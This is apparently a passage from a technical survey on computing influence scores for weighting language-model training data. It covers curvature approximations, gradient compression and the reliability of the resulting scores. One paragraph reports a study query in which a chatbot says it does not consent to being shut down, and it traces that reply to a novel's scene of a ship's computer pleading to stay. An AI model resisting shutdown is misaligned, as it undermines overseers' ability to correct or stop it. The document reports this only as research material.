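K-FAC averages inputs and gradients separately, so it loses the connection between them. For example, a layer with one input and one output might have input $a = 2$ and output gradient $g = 0$ on half of the tokens, and $a = 0$ and $g = 2$ on the other half. The weight's gradient $ga$ is then always zero, so the true curvature is zero. But $a^2$ and $g^2$ both average 2, and K-FAC multiplies these averages to get 4. If $a$ and $g$ are instead both 2 on the same half of the tokens and both 0 on the other half, the true curvature is 8, but K-FAC still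 gets 4.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, fixes much of this. It finds the principal directions of $A$ and $S$, which are the columns of two matrices $Q_A$ and $Q_S$. It then makes a second pass over the data to measure the average squared gradient along each combined direction, and uses that as the curvature, where K-FAC would use the product of an eigenvalue of $A$ and an eigenvalue of $S$. In the example with one input and one output, EK-FAC gets both cases right.

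To apply the damped inverse, the developer rotates $V$ into the new directions by computing $Q_S^\top V Q_A$, divides each entry by its measured curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotates the result back. For the layer in the table, the two rotation matrices and the 45 million measured curvatures together have 183 million entries, about four times the layer's parameter count. Storing these entries for a model with 96 such layers would take 70 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

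EK-FAC has errors that more data or computation cannot remove. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it corrects the curvature along each direction but not the directions themselves, so the approximation is wrong if the true principal directions do not each combine one direction of $A$ with one of $S$. LiSSA, by contrast, approaches the exact damped product if it runs for long enough.

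### The first run on a large language model

Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for four language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023). Before that, the largest models with influence scores were image models with 300 million parameters.

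They reached that size partly by scoring only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treating the attention layers as fixed. For the largest models, they also split each layer's curvature into smaller blocks to save memory. In each layer, they set the damping to a tenth of the average eigenvalue.

The aim was to explain the models' behaviour rather than to weight their training data. One query was a chatbot's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

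Grosse and colleagues tested the scores' accuracy only at much smaller sizes, on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. They compared the scores with the results of a modified training problem that keeps the parameters close to their trained values, not with actual retraining. EK-FAC matched these results about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than a plain product of gradients. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster for several queries, because LiSSA has to start again for each one. That advantage would be smaller with a single validation loss.

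In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Weighting passages in proportion to their influence could therefore cut the effective sample size sharply. Averaging influence over many validation examples would probably spread the weight more evenly than using a single query.

EK-FAC is still in use. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) combines it with damping and compressed gradients to select training data for Llama-3.1-8B.

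### What better curvature buys

Each simplification reduces the computation required, but a more accurate Hessian would not necessarily give more useful scores. This is because the derivation of the score relies on assumptions that are false for neural networks, and the resulting errors could outweigh any error in the curvature. Two studies from 2025 retrained models to test whether a more accurate Hessian helps.

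Both use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data, often half of it each time. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples to predict how the retrained model will perform on a test example. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results, so 1 means the predictions put all the subsets in the right order and 0 means the predicted order is uncorrelated with the actual one.

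In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The networks classified 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For every setting, they trained about 5,000 models, using 50 random seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data. They then introduced the approximations one at a time and recorded how much each lowered the LDS.

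The exact Hessian generally gave the best scores and K-FAC the worst. For a network with eight layers, the total loss in LDS between the two divided up as follows:

| Step | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Drop interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Use EK-FAC within each layer | −2% | 30% | 9% |
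| Go from EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues explain most of the loss in influence quality, but here they always account for less than half of it. The main cause depends on how long the network has trained. Early on, while the network still makes large errors, the part of the Hessian that Gauss–Newton drops is important. Later, the interactions between layers matter most.

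EK-FAC ignores all of these interactions. This is a concern for language models, which have dozens of layers, because Hong and colleagues found that the interactions grew with depth. But they also cite theoretical work in which interactions between blocks become relatively weaker as the number of possible outputs grows, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. That theory covers only networks with at most one hidden layer, and the paper's experiments included no transformers, so it is unclear which effect would be larger in a language model.

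Wang and colleagues tested a way to improve on EK-FAC without computing the exact Hessian. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and corrects it with a version of the LiSSA update:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,(\hat G + \lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G + \lambda I)\,x - v\big],$$

where $\hat G$ is the EK-FAC approximation and $\tilde G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix on a fresh batch. The bracket measures how far $x$ is from solving the equation, and the approximate inverse rescales the correction so that flat directions no longer lag far behind. Suppose that EK-FAC puts the curvature of a flat direction at 0.002 when it is really 0.001. With no damping and a step size of 1, each step halves the error, and ten steps reduce it a thousandfold. LiSSA would take thousands of steps to do the same.

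ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. In one comparison, the same step size worked best for ASTRA on all four datasets, while the best step size for the LiSSA update varied by a factor of 100.

Better solutions also gave better predictions. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost all of the seven settings that Wang and colleagues tried, with an LDS of around 0.5 in many of them. Averaging the scores of several models trained with different random seeds often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, an image network, where averaging gave an LDS of 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. That gain is weak evidence about language models, because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, which most language models don't have.

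The only language model in the study was GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 passages from Wikipedia. Even at that size, measuring the LDS took 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

In another experiment, on two sets of small images, Wang and colleagues kept only the steeper directions of the inverse product and discarded the flatter ones. The LDS fell clearly, so the flat directions carry much of the useful information. LiSSA reaches these directions last and strong damping suppresses them, which helps to explain why an accurate inverse matters.

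ASTRA adds a modest amount of computation when used for weighting, because a developer with one validation loss needs a few hundred extra steps in total, regardless of how many training examples are scored.

### Leaving the curvature out

The cheapest option is to do without the inverse. A single SGD step of size $\eta$ on example $i$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell_i$, which changes the validation loss by about $-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top\nabla\ell_i$. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up this effect over checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training:

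$$s_i^{\text{TracIn}} = -\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)^\top\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

With the minus sign, positive scores still mark harmful examples. TracIn doesn't assume that the model has reached a minimum. It uses only gradients, but it has to compute them at every checkpoint.

TracIn counts only the immediate effect of each training step, not how later training changes that effect. If an example moves the parameters in a direction of high curvature, training on other examples soon moves them back, while a change in a direction of low curvature persists. TracIn doesn't distinguish between the two because it leaves out the inverse Hessian.

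The formula also assumes SGD, but most language models train with Adam. LESS, a 2024 method for selecting instruction data, corrects for this by replacing each training gradient with the update that Adam would make for that example, using the running averages saved from training. This can change a score's sign. For example, a model might have two parameters whose gradients typically have sizes 1 and 0.01. If we ignore its averaging of past gradients, Adam divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size, so an example with the gradient (0.5, 0.01) moves the parameters in proportion to (0.5, 1). If the validation gradient is (1, −1), the plain product is 0.49 and the example looks helpful. With Adam's scaling, the product is −0.5, so the example is harmful.

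LESS also scales the vectors to the same length, because short responses tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank too high. The score then reflects only whether an example pushes the model in a useful direction, not how strongly. That is enough to rank examples for selection but less suitable for setting graded weights. Adam's scaling also doesn't replace the Hessian, because it adjusts each parameter separately and leaves out the effect of later training.

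In comparisons by Wang and colleagues, TracIn generally predicted the results of retraining less well than ASTRA. But they also point to public comparisons in which LiSSA's scores did worse than plain gradient products, so using a badly computed inverse can give worse scores than using no inverse.

### Sampling around the trained model

Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse in a different way. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained model with a cloud of similar models. Parameters with a low training loss are more probable, and a penalty keeps the cloud close to the trained values $\hat\theta$:

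$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell_i(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2\Big).$$

Raising the weight of example $i$ shifts this cloud toward models that do well on the example. The resulting rate of change in the average validation loss is exactly

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{val}}]}{\partial w_i} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_i(\theta),\,L_{\text{val}}(\theta)\big).$$

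If models that do better on the example also tend to do better on the validation set, the covariance is positive and the example is helpful.

In the earlier worked example with points 1, 2 and 6, the covariance formula comes close to the ordinary score. Without the penalty, the cloud is a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1/3. The formula gives −0.72, −0.39 and +0.94, while the ordinary slopes are −0.67, −0.33 and +1. Each covariance value is lower by 1/18 because putting more weight on any point also narrows the cloud. This effect fades as the dataset grows.

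Kreer and colleagues draw samples from the cloud by continuing training from $\hat\theta$ with small steps, random noise and a pull back toward that point. At each sample they compute the loss on every training and validation example. The method requires no curvature matrix or separate gradient for each example, and it works for any kind of layer, whereas EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional ones.

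The results on accuracy are mixed. On small images with ResNet-9, the method matched EK-FAC at predicting the effects of retraining, but took about five times as long. Wang and colleagues found EK-FAC to be especially weak on ResNet-9, so it is an easy baseline to match there. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, their method did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of drawing good samples for language models, and do not yet know how best to choose the noise level and the strength of the pull.

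For larger language models, they measured only speed. On the largest Pythia models, their method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but they scored just 400 training passages against 18 queries, with a separate score for every token. Weighting a training set is a very different task. With the same 2,000 samples, scoring 100,000 examples would take 200 million forward passes, in which the model processes an example without computing a gradient. EK-FAC needs one gradient per example, which takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Even with two more passes over the whole dataset to fit its matrices, EK-FAC would need less than 1/200 of the computation.

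## Computing and storing a gradient for every example

Even with the curvature problem solved, computing a gradient for every training example is a second bottleneck. The influence score multiplies $H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{val}}$, which a developer computes once, by $\nabla\ell_i$, the gradient for example $i$. Ordinary training doesn't produce these gradients separately because it needs only their sum over each batch. To weight a million generated examples, the developer has to run the model forward and backward on all of them and keep each example's gradient separate.

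A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes roughly four. Computing every gradient therefore takes about as much computation as one epoch of training on the same data. For *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) needed about 68 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor to compute gradients for 2.2 million examples with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a million examples would take about 31 hours.

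The gradients also take up a lot of storage. Each has 7 billion entries, or 14 GB at two bytes per entry, so a million of them would fill 14 petabytes. LoRA reduces the total, but not by enough. The video detector described earlier has 80.7 million LoRA parameters, and a million gradients of that size would still fill 161 terabytes. Compressing each full gradient to 8,192 numbers would bring the total down to about 16 GB.

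A developer with a single validation loss doesn't need to store gradients, because they can discard each one after computing its score. They could even skip each example's backward pass. Apart from its sign, the score is the rate at which the example's loss changes as the parameters move along $H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{val}}$, which can be estimated with two forward passes. But this saves only a third of the computation, and rounding errors could easily be larger than the small change in loss between the two passes.

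Stored gradients are useful when the developer wants to try several validation sets, score validation examples separately or measure how much the training examples overlap.

### Random projection

A random projection replaces a gradient of $p$ entries with a much shorter vector, called a sketch. The developer fills a matrix $\Phi$ of $k$ rows and $p$ columns with random values of $+1/\sqrt{k}$ and $-1/\sqrt{k}$, and stores $\Phi g$ instead of $g$. On average, inner products stay the same:

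$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Phi a)^\top(\Phi b)\big] = a^\top b.$$

The vectors $a = (3, 1)$ and $b = (1, 2)$ have an inner product of 5. With the signs (+, +), their signed entries sum to 4 and 3, and the product of these sums is 12. With (+, −), the sums are 2 and −1, and the product is −2. The other two sign patterns give the same products, so the average is 5. The products of matching entries keep their sign because each random sign multiplies itself, while the cross terms cancel on average.

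A sketch with $k$ entries averages $k$ such products, so the typical error is about $\|a\|\|b\|/\sqrt{k}$, however many entries the original gradients have. With $k = 8{,}192$, the cosine of the angle between two gradients is typically off by about 0.011. An error of that size matters little for an example whose cosine with the validation gradient is 0.2, but it can reverse the order of examples whose cosines are smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, and even flip the signs of those cosines.

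*Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, uses this property to compute one sketch per example and reuse it for every query. It also notes that a dense $\Phi$ would be too large to store. For 7 billion parameters and 8,192 rows, the matrix would have 57 trillion entries, so practical methods use more structured projections.

The inverse curvature in the middle of the influence score complicates projection. If the developer multiplies both gradients by $H^{-1/2}$ before projecting them, the score is a plain inner product, and projection preserves it as described above. Many methods project first and estimate the curvature from the sketches, which takes less computation. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, prove that without damping, this preserves the scores exactly only if the sketch has at least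 as many entries as the curvature matrix has nonzero eigenvalues. With damping $\lambda$, the necessary length depends on the effective dimension, $\sum_j h_j/(h_j+\lambda)$, where the $h_j$ are the eigenvalues.

Suppose that 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1, a million have a curvature of 0.0001, and the damping $\lambda$ is 0.01. The matrix has 1,001,000 nonzero eigenvalues, but its effective dimension is only about 10,900. Stronger damping allows shorter sketches, but it also shrinks the contribution of the flat directions.

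### Projecting each layer

LoGra, which Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2025) introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, makes the projection itself manageable by working layer by layer. Like K-FAC, it uses the layer's inputs $a_t$ and output gradients $g_t$ for each token $t$. LoGra shortens both vectors with small random matrices and then multiplies them:

$$\tilde G_i = \sum_t \big(P_{\text{out}}^\top g_t\big)\big(P_{\text{in}}^\top a_t\big)^\top.$$

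For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, LoGra might shorten the inputs to 64 numbers and the output gradients to 128, which gives a sketch of 8,192 numbers without ever holding the full gradient in memory. The two random matrices that do this have 1.7 million entries in total, while a dense projection of the same layer would need 369 billion.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used two-sided projection on the whole pretraining set of an 8-billion-parameter model, 365 million passages with 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, turns each gradient into

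$$G_i = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla\ell_i}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and then scales it to length one. The division by $\sqrt{V}$ uses the optimizer's running averages to even out parameters with unusually large gradients. $P$ projects the result to 65,536 numbers, and the correction matrix $R$ takes the place of the Hessian. The influence of a passage on a query is the inner product of their two vectors.

TrackStar was built to trace facts, with queries such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". When Chang and colleagues estimated $R$ from the training passages alone, the top results largely copied the template of the query. They therefore mixed in a second matrix, estimated from the queries:

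$$R = \mu R_{\text{eval}} + (1-\mu) R_{\text{train}},$$

with $\mu$ at 0.90 or 0.99. This suppresses whatever the queries have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".

The same correction could be harmful in weighting. If the validation set consists of good replies to customers, the developer wants to reward what those replies have in common. Scaling to length one also makes the scores less suitable for graded weights, as it does in LESS. TrackStar's scores are probably better for finding the source of an answer than for deciding how much weight to give an example.

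Chang and colleagues also found that results on small collections can be misleading. They scored TRAK, an earlier projection method, by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first. TRAK reached 0.401 when each query came with only 300 distractor sentences, but 0.001 on all 19.6 million sentences.

### Compressing the sketches

Longer sketches are more accurate. When Li and colleagues made LoGra's sketches 16 times as long on GPT-2, its LDS rose from 0.137 to 0.312. But storage grows in proportion to the length, and the curvature matrix of the sketches grows with the square of the length. Li and colleagues' method, LoRIF, makes long sketches practical in three steps.

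First, LoRIF projects each layer's gradient as LoGra does, but to a larger matrix. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, one setting gives a matrix of 688 by 256, or 176,128 numbers.

Second, it approximates this matrix by the product of a column and a row, $\tilde G_i \approx u_i v_i^\top$, and stores only $u_i$ and $v_i$. That takes 944 numbers, 187 times fewer than the full matrix. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the approximation captured only 31% to 39% of the squared size of the gradients. It is still worthwhile because, for a given amount of storage, using a longer sketch improves accuracy more than approximating a short one better.

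Third, LoRIF simplifies the curvature matrix, which in full would take 124 GB for this layer at four bytes per entry. LoRIF finds the $r$ directions in which the training sketches vary most and measures the curvature only in those. It treats the curvature in all other directions as zero, so the damped inverse there is $1/\lambda$. With $r = 256$, the stored directions take 180 MB.

For large models, where measuring the LDS is too expensive, Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score. They took one training step on the examples that a method ranked highest for a query and measured how much the probability of the query's answer rose. (One GiB is about 1.07 GB.)

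| Model | Method | Tail-patch score | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, shorter sketches | 0.495% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, longer sketches | 0.986% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 0.177% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, shorter sketches | 0.262% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
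| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, longer sketches | 0.391% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

LoRIF is much more accurate than LoGra on both models, but the tail-patch score tests only the few highest-ranked examples. Weighting needs good scores for the whole dataset, including the harmful examples. On GPT-2, where Li and colleagues could measure the LDS, LoRIF reached 0.343 at best. EK-FAC reached 0.394 without compressing the gradients, but took 20 hours to score 487 queries.

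Another test compared LoRIF and LoGra scores with true leave-one-out effects on a set of 1,024 passages. Measuring the effects of removing just 50 passages took 2,550 training runs, because each measurement needed 50 random seeds. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra.

The savings in query time matter little for weighting. With the shorter sketches, LoRIF cuts 12 minutes from the time for 1,000 queries on OLMo-3-7B, but both methods first spend about 68 hours on the gradients.

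### One bit per coordinate

Random projection treats all directions alike, although some matter far more to the scores than others. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, choose the directions from the data. Their method, EOGP, appeared in September 2026 and processes each linear layer as follows:

1. It expresses the gradient in EK-FAC's directions and keeps the 262,144 with the highest curvature. It divides each coordinate by $\sqrt{h+\lambda}$, where $h$ is the curvature in that direction, so that influence becomes a plain inner product.
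2. It applies principal component analysis to the coordinates of about 10,000 examples, to find the combinations that account for most of their size. A typical setting keeps 2,048 combinations. This step partly corrects EK-FAC's directions.
3. It stores only the sign of each of the 2,048 coordinates, plus one scale for the layer, equal to their average absolute value.

For example, the coordinates 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 become the signs +, −, + and − with a scale of 0.45. The validation gradient goes through the first two steps but keeps its full precision.

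The signs and scale take 258 bytes per layer. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, that is 58 KB per example, compared with 13 GB for the uncompressed gradient. A million examples would take 58 GB, but the matrices for the second step would add about 240 GB, so the method saves the most on datasets far larger than a million examples.

On GPT-2, EOGP had a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than LoGra, LoRIF and GraSS did with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of K-FAC on uncompressed gradients, which take 162 MB each.

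For OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues measured only how well the compressed scores reproduced EK-FAC's ranking of 1,000 examples. With less than 16 KB per example, EOGP remained competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. The comparison could favour EOGP because it uses EK-FAC's directions, but EOGP still did better when Heo and colleagues gave LoGra and GraSS the same curvature correction. On GPT-2, closer agreement with EK-FAC was also associated with a higher LDS, although even a perfect match to EK-FAC's ranking would include its errors.

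On an Nvidia B200, EOGP took 0.100 seconds per example on the 7-billion-parameter model, and LoGra took 0.132 seconds. EOGP would take 28 hours to process a million examples. Better compression hardly reduces this time because every example still needs a forward and backward pass through the model.

### Estimating gradients from landmarks

Influence Distillation, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, avoids most of these backward passes. In *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) start from the effect of a single training step. One step of gradient descent with weights $w$ moves the parameters by $-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i$. A second-order approximation of the validation loss after this step gives the problem

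$$\min_w\; -p^\top w + \frac{\eta}{2}\,w^\top Q\,w, \qquad p_i = \nabla\ell_i^\top\nabla L_{\text{val}}, \qquad Q_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\nabla\ell_i^\top H_{\text{val}}\nabla\ell_j.$$

Here $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the validation loss, which the formula doesn't invert. A large $p_i$ means example $i$ helps by itself. $Q_{ij}$ is large when two examples push the model the same way along a direction in which the validation loss curves strongly, so the second term penalizes redundancy.

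The exact solution, $w = \frac{1}{\eta}Q^{-1}p$, can contain negative or huge weights. Nikdan and colleagues tried it on a linear model trained on 256 real images and 256 synthetic ones, and the weights were no longer valid after one step. They therefore require weights that are at least zero and average 1, and add a penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ that discourages large ones. If the step size is small enough to ignore $Q$, the solution is

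$$w_i = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{p_i+\tau}{\rho}\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is whatever number makes the weights average 1.

In the earlier worked example, the points 1, 2 and 6 have $p$ values of 2, 1 and −3. With $\rho = 1$, the weights are 2, 1 and 0, as with the clipping rule. With $\rho = 6$, they are 1.33, 1.17 and 0.5. The fit is then 2.22 and the validation loss is 0.025, compared with 0.22 for clipping and 0.125 for dropping the point 6. A very small $\rho$ would put all the weight on the point 1, and a very large one would make the weights nearly equal.

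Adam requires two changes. It rescales each entry of a gradient, and its running average of past gradients keeps moving the model whatever the new weights are. Nikdan and colleagues train briefly, then treat Adam's running averages as fixed, which gives

$$p_i^{\text{Adam}} = (a\odot\nabla\ell_i)^\top\Big(\nabla L_{\text{val}} - \frac{\eta}{n}H_{\text{val}}\,b\Big).$$

The vector $a$ contains Adam's scaling factors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $b$ is the part of the update that comes from past gradients. The second bracket approximates the validation gradient at the point the model would reach using past gradients alone. $Q$ uses the same rescaled training gradients.

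In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the second-order term was negligible at practical step sizes, so the main experiments omit it. Without the term, the method needs much less computation but no longer penalizes redundancy.

The other saving comes from computing gradients for only a few examples, called landmarks. In the main experiments, these were 4,096 random examples from a pool of 200,000. Nikdan and colleagues also compute an embedding for every example in the pool, which records how the output of the model's first four blocks changes when the parameters move in two random directions. This takes little compute and needs no backward pass. They then express each embedding as a combination of the landmarks' embeddings and combine the landmarks' scores in the same proportions. If an example's embedding is 0.7 times that of landmark A plus 0.3 times that of landmark B, its estimated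 score is $0.7\,p_A + 0.3\,p_B$.

Four models were fine-tuned on 10,000 examples selected from the pool, which was a sample of the Tulu V2 instruction data. The table shows the average gain over random selection, in percentage points, across six tasks, including mathematics, code and reading comprehension. The RDS+ method compares the model's internal representations of training and target examples.

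| Model | Influence Distillation | RDS+ | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +2.30 | +1.85 | +2.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.77 | +1.65 | +0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6.52 | +4.28 | +7.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.18 | −0.28 | 0.00 |

Influence Distillation did better than RDS+ on three of the four models and selected data 2.9 to 3.5 times faster. The gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B came almost entirely from one reading comprehension test, where accuracy rose from 16.5% to 54.4% and varied widely between runs. The gain on Qwen2.5-3B was too small to mean much.

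The speed-up also excludes the brief training on 10,000 random examples before scoring. By the paper's method of counting operations, including this training would reduce the speed-up over RDS+ on Llama-2-7B from 3.2 times to about 2.2 times. Landmarks still have a large advantage over a full gradient pass, because scoring with them takes only about a tenth of the computation.

These models trained on the selected examples with equal weights. When Nikdan and colleagues instead multiplied each example's loss by its weight, the average gain on Llama-2-7B fell from 1.93 points to 1.48. They suggest that some selected examples had weights so close to zero that the model hardly trained on them. The evidence therefore supports using the method to select examples more than using it to weight them.

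### Keeping the scores current

Researchers who trace a model's answers to its training data usually study a finished model, so they can compute the gradients once and reuse them for every later question. Weighting is harder because the developer uses the influence scores to train the model further, which changes the gradients.

How quickly the scores become outdated depends on the stage of training. Nikdan and colleagues tracked gradients while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and found that the gradient directions changed substantially in the first steps but soon stabilized. This supports scoring the data once after a short warm-up. The scores can still change even when the directions are stable, since the gradient of an example shrinks as the model learns it. Nikdan and colleagues expect larger shifts during pretraining, which takes much longer, and suggest selecting data repeatedly in that case.

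Each new set of scores takes about as much computation as an epoch of training. For a run of three epochs, scoring the data once adds about 33% to the computation, scoring it before every epoch adds 100%, and scoring it ten times per epoch multiplies the total by 11. Scoring takes a larger share of the computation when a developer discards most of the data. If a developer computes gradients for 200,000 examples, selects 10,000, and trains on those for two epochs, scoring takes ten times as much computation as training.

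A generator that keeps producing examples requires even more computation. If it adds 100,000 examples at a time until there are a million, and the developer retrains the model and updates all the weights after each addition, every example needs a new gradient each time because the stored sketches were computed with the previous model. That makes 5.5 million gradients instead of one million, or about 153 hours at EOGP's speed instead of 28.

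If the developer kept the old model for scoring, only the new examples would need gradients, but the scores would ignore what the model has learned since. With a rule that predicts weights for unseen examples, the developer could skip most of the new gradients. Landmarks could cut the 153 hours to roughly 15, if the developer chooses new landmarks when the generator starts producing a different kind of text.

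## Errors that remain when the computation is affordable

Influence scores can mispredict the result of retraining even when every gradient is computed and the curvature is inverted accurately. Fine-tuning a language model violates the assumptions behind the formula, and the scores do not account for the optimizer or the randomness of training.

### Stopping before a minimum

In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that influence scores for neural networks often failed to match leave-one-out retraining, and they called the scores "fragile". Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to its sources. They trained a network, deleted one random example, and went from true retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, each of which added one approximation. They did this for 20 examples and measured how far each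 step moved the model's outputs on the training data. For a small language model, a two-layer transformer, the average distances were:

| Step | Change in outputs |
|---|---|
| Continue from the trained parameters instead of starting again | 57.9 |
| Penalize movement away from those parameters (damping) | 30.8 |
| Leave out changes that further training would cause anyway | 61.7 |
| Treat the response to the deletion as a straight line | 5.0 |
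| Compute the inverse product with LiSSA | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, which has a single minimum, all five distances were zero to three decimal places.

The third step is large because the transformer had not finished training. Suppose that training in the earlier example with points 1, 2 and 6 had stopped at 4 instead of 3. Further training without the 6 would move the fit to 1.5, a change of −2.5, but −1.0 of that comes from finishing the training and would occur even if the 6 were kept.

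Bae and colleagues then defined a problem that already includes the first three steps. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters where training stopped and $u_j(\theta)$ the model's outputs on example $j$. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} D_j\big(u_j(\theta),\,u_j(\theta^s)\big) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

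The Bregman divergence $D_j$ measures how far the outputs have moved. It is the loss at the new outputs minus a linear approximation of the loss taken at the old outputs. With cross-entropy, minimizing it trains the model to reproduce its own earlier predictions. The model must keep its predictions and parameters roughly as they are while adjusting to a change in the weight of example $i$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the solution is $\theta^s$, even if training stopped early.

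Differentiating at that point gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\theta^s),$$

which is the damped Gauss–Newton formula. The part of the Hessian that Gauss–Newton drops is exactly zero here, because $D_j$ has no slope at the old outputs. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes the same point: the formula is exact for this problem and not just an approximation to the original one.

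Evidence from small networks strongly supports this reading. Across four datasets, Bae and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.00 to 0.12 between influence scores and the results of retraining from scratch, but at least 0.91 between the scores and the PBRF. For four convolutional networks, the correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.52 to 0.99. The PBRF is also the modified training problem that Grosse and colleagues used to test their scores.

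A developer who retrains from the original checkpoint with new data weights still wants to know the effect of retraining. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) likens influence functions to fine-tuning close to the final parameters, so the scores should be more reliable for a developer who continues training the current model than for one who retrains. Even then, real training keeps changing the predictions on the other training examples, which the PBRF holds steady.

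Convexity matters less than the original derivation suggests. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) proved that the exact derivative of the final parameters through an SGD run approaches the influence formula at whichever local minimum the run reaches, apart from movement in perfectly flat directions. The proof requires certain conditions, including step sizes that shrink suitably. On a small regression task, predictions from the derivative and the formula had a correlation of about 90% late in training. This late agreement offers little assurance for a language model that trains for one to three epochs.

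### Optimizer, data order and learning rate

The influence score contains no learning rate, optimizer state or step number. Two copies of an example get the same score even if the model sees one at the start of training and the other at the end, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. They instead estimate the effect of removing an example from the particular step $t$ at which the model trained on it. For SGD, the change in validation loss is approximately

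$$\eta_t\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big]\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_T$ is the final model, $\eta_k$ the learning rate at step $k$ and $H_k$ the Hessian on that step's batch. The product describes how later training erases the example's effect. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1, each later step keeps 99% of it. An example seen 100 steps before the end retains 37% of its effect in that direction, and one seen 500 steps before the end retains 0.7%. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, even the earlier example retains 99.5%.

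Wang and colleagues measured these effects while training Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. Influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually toward the end. Selecting good batches during only the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of selecting them throughout.

The order of the training data matters for weighting mainly when it is systematic. If the developer reshuffles the data for the next run, a score tied to an example's old position is not much use, and an average over positions is better. But G-DAUG always trained on generated questions before human-written ones. Later training on the human data would partly erase the effect of the generated questions, and an ordinary influence score can't account for this.

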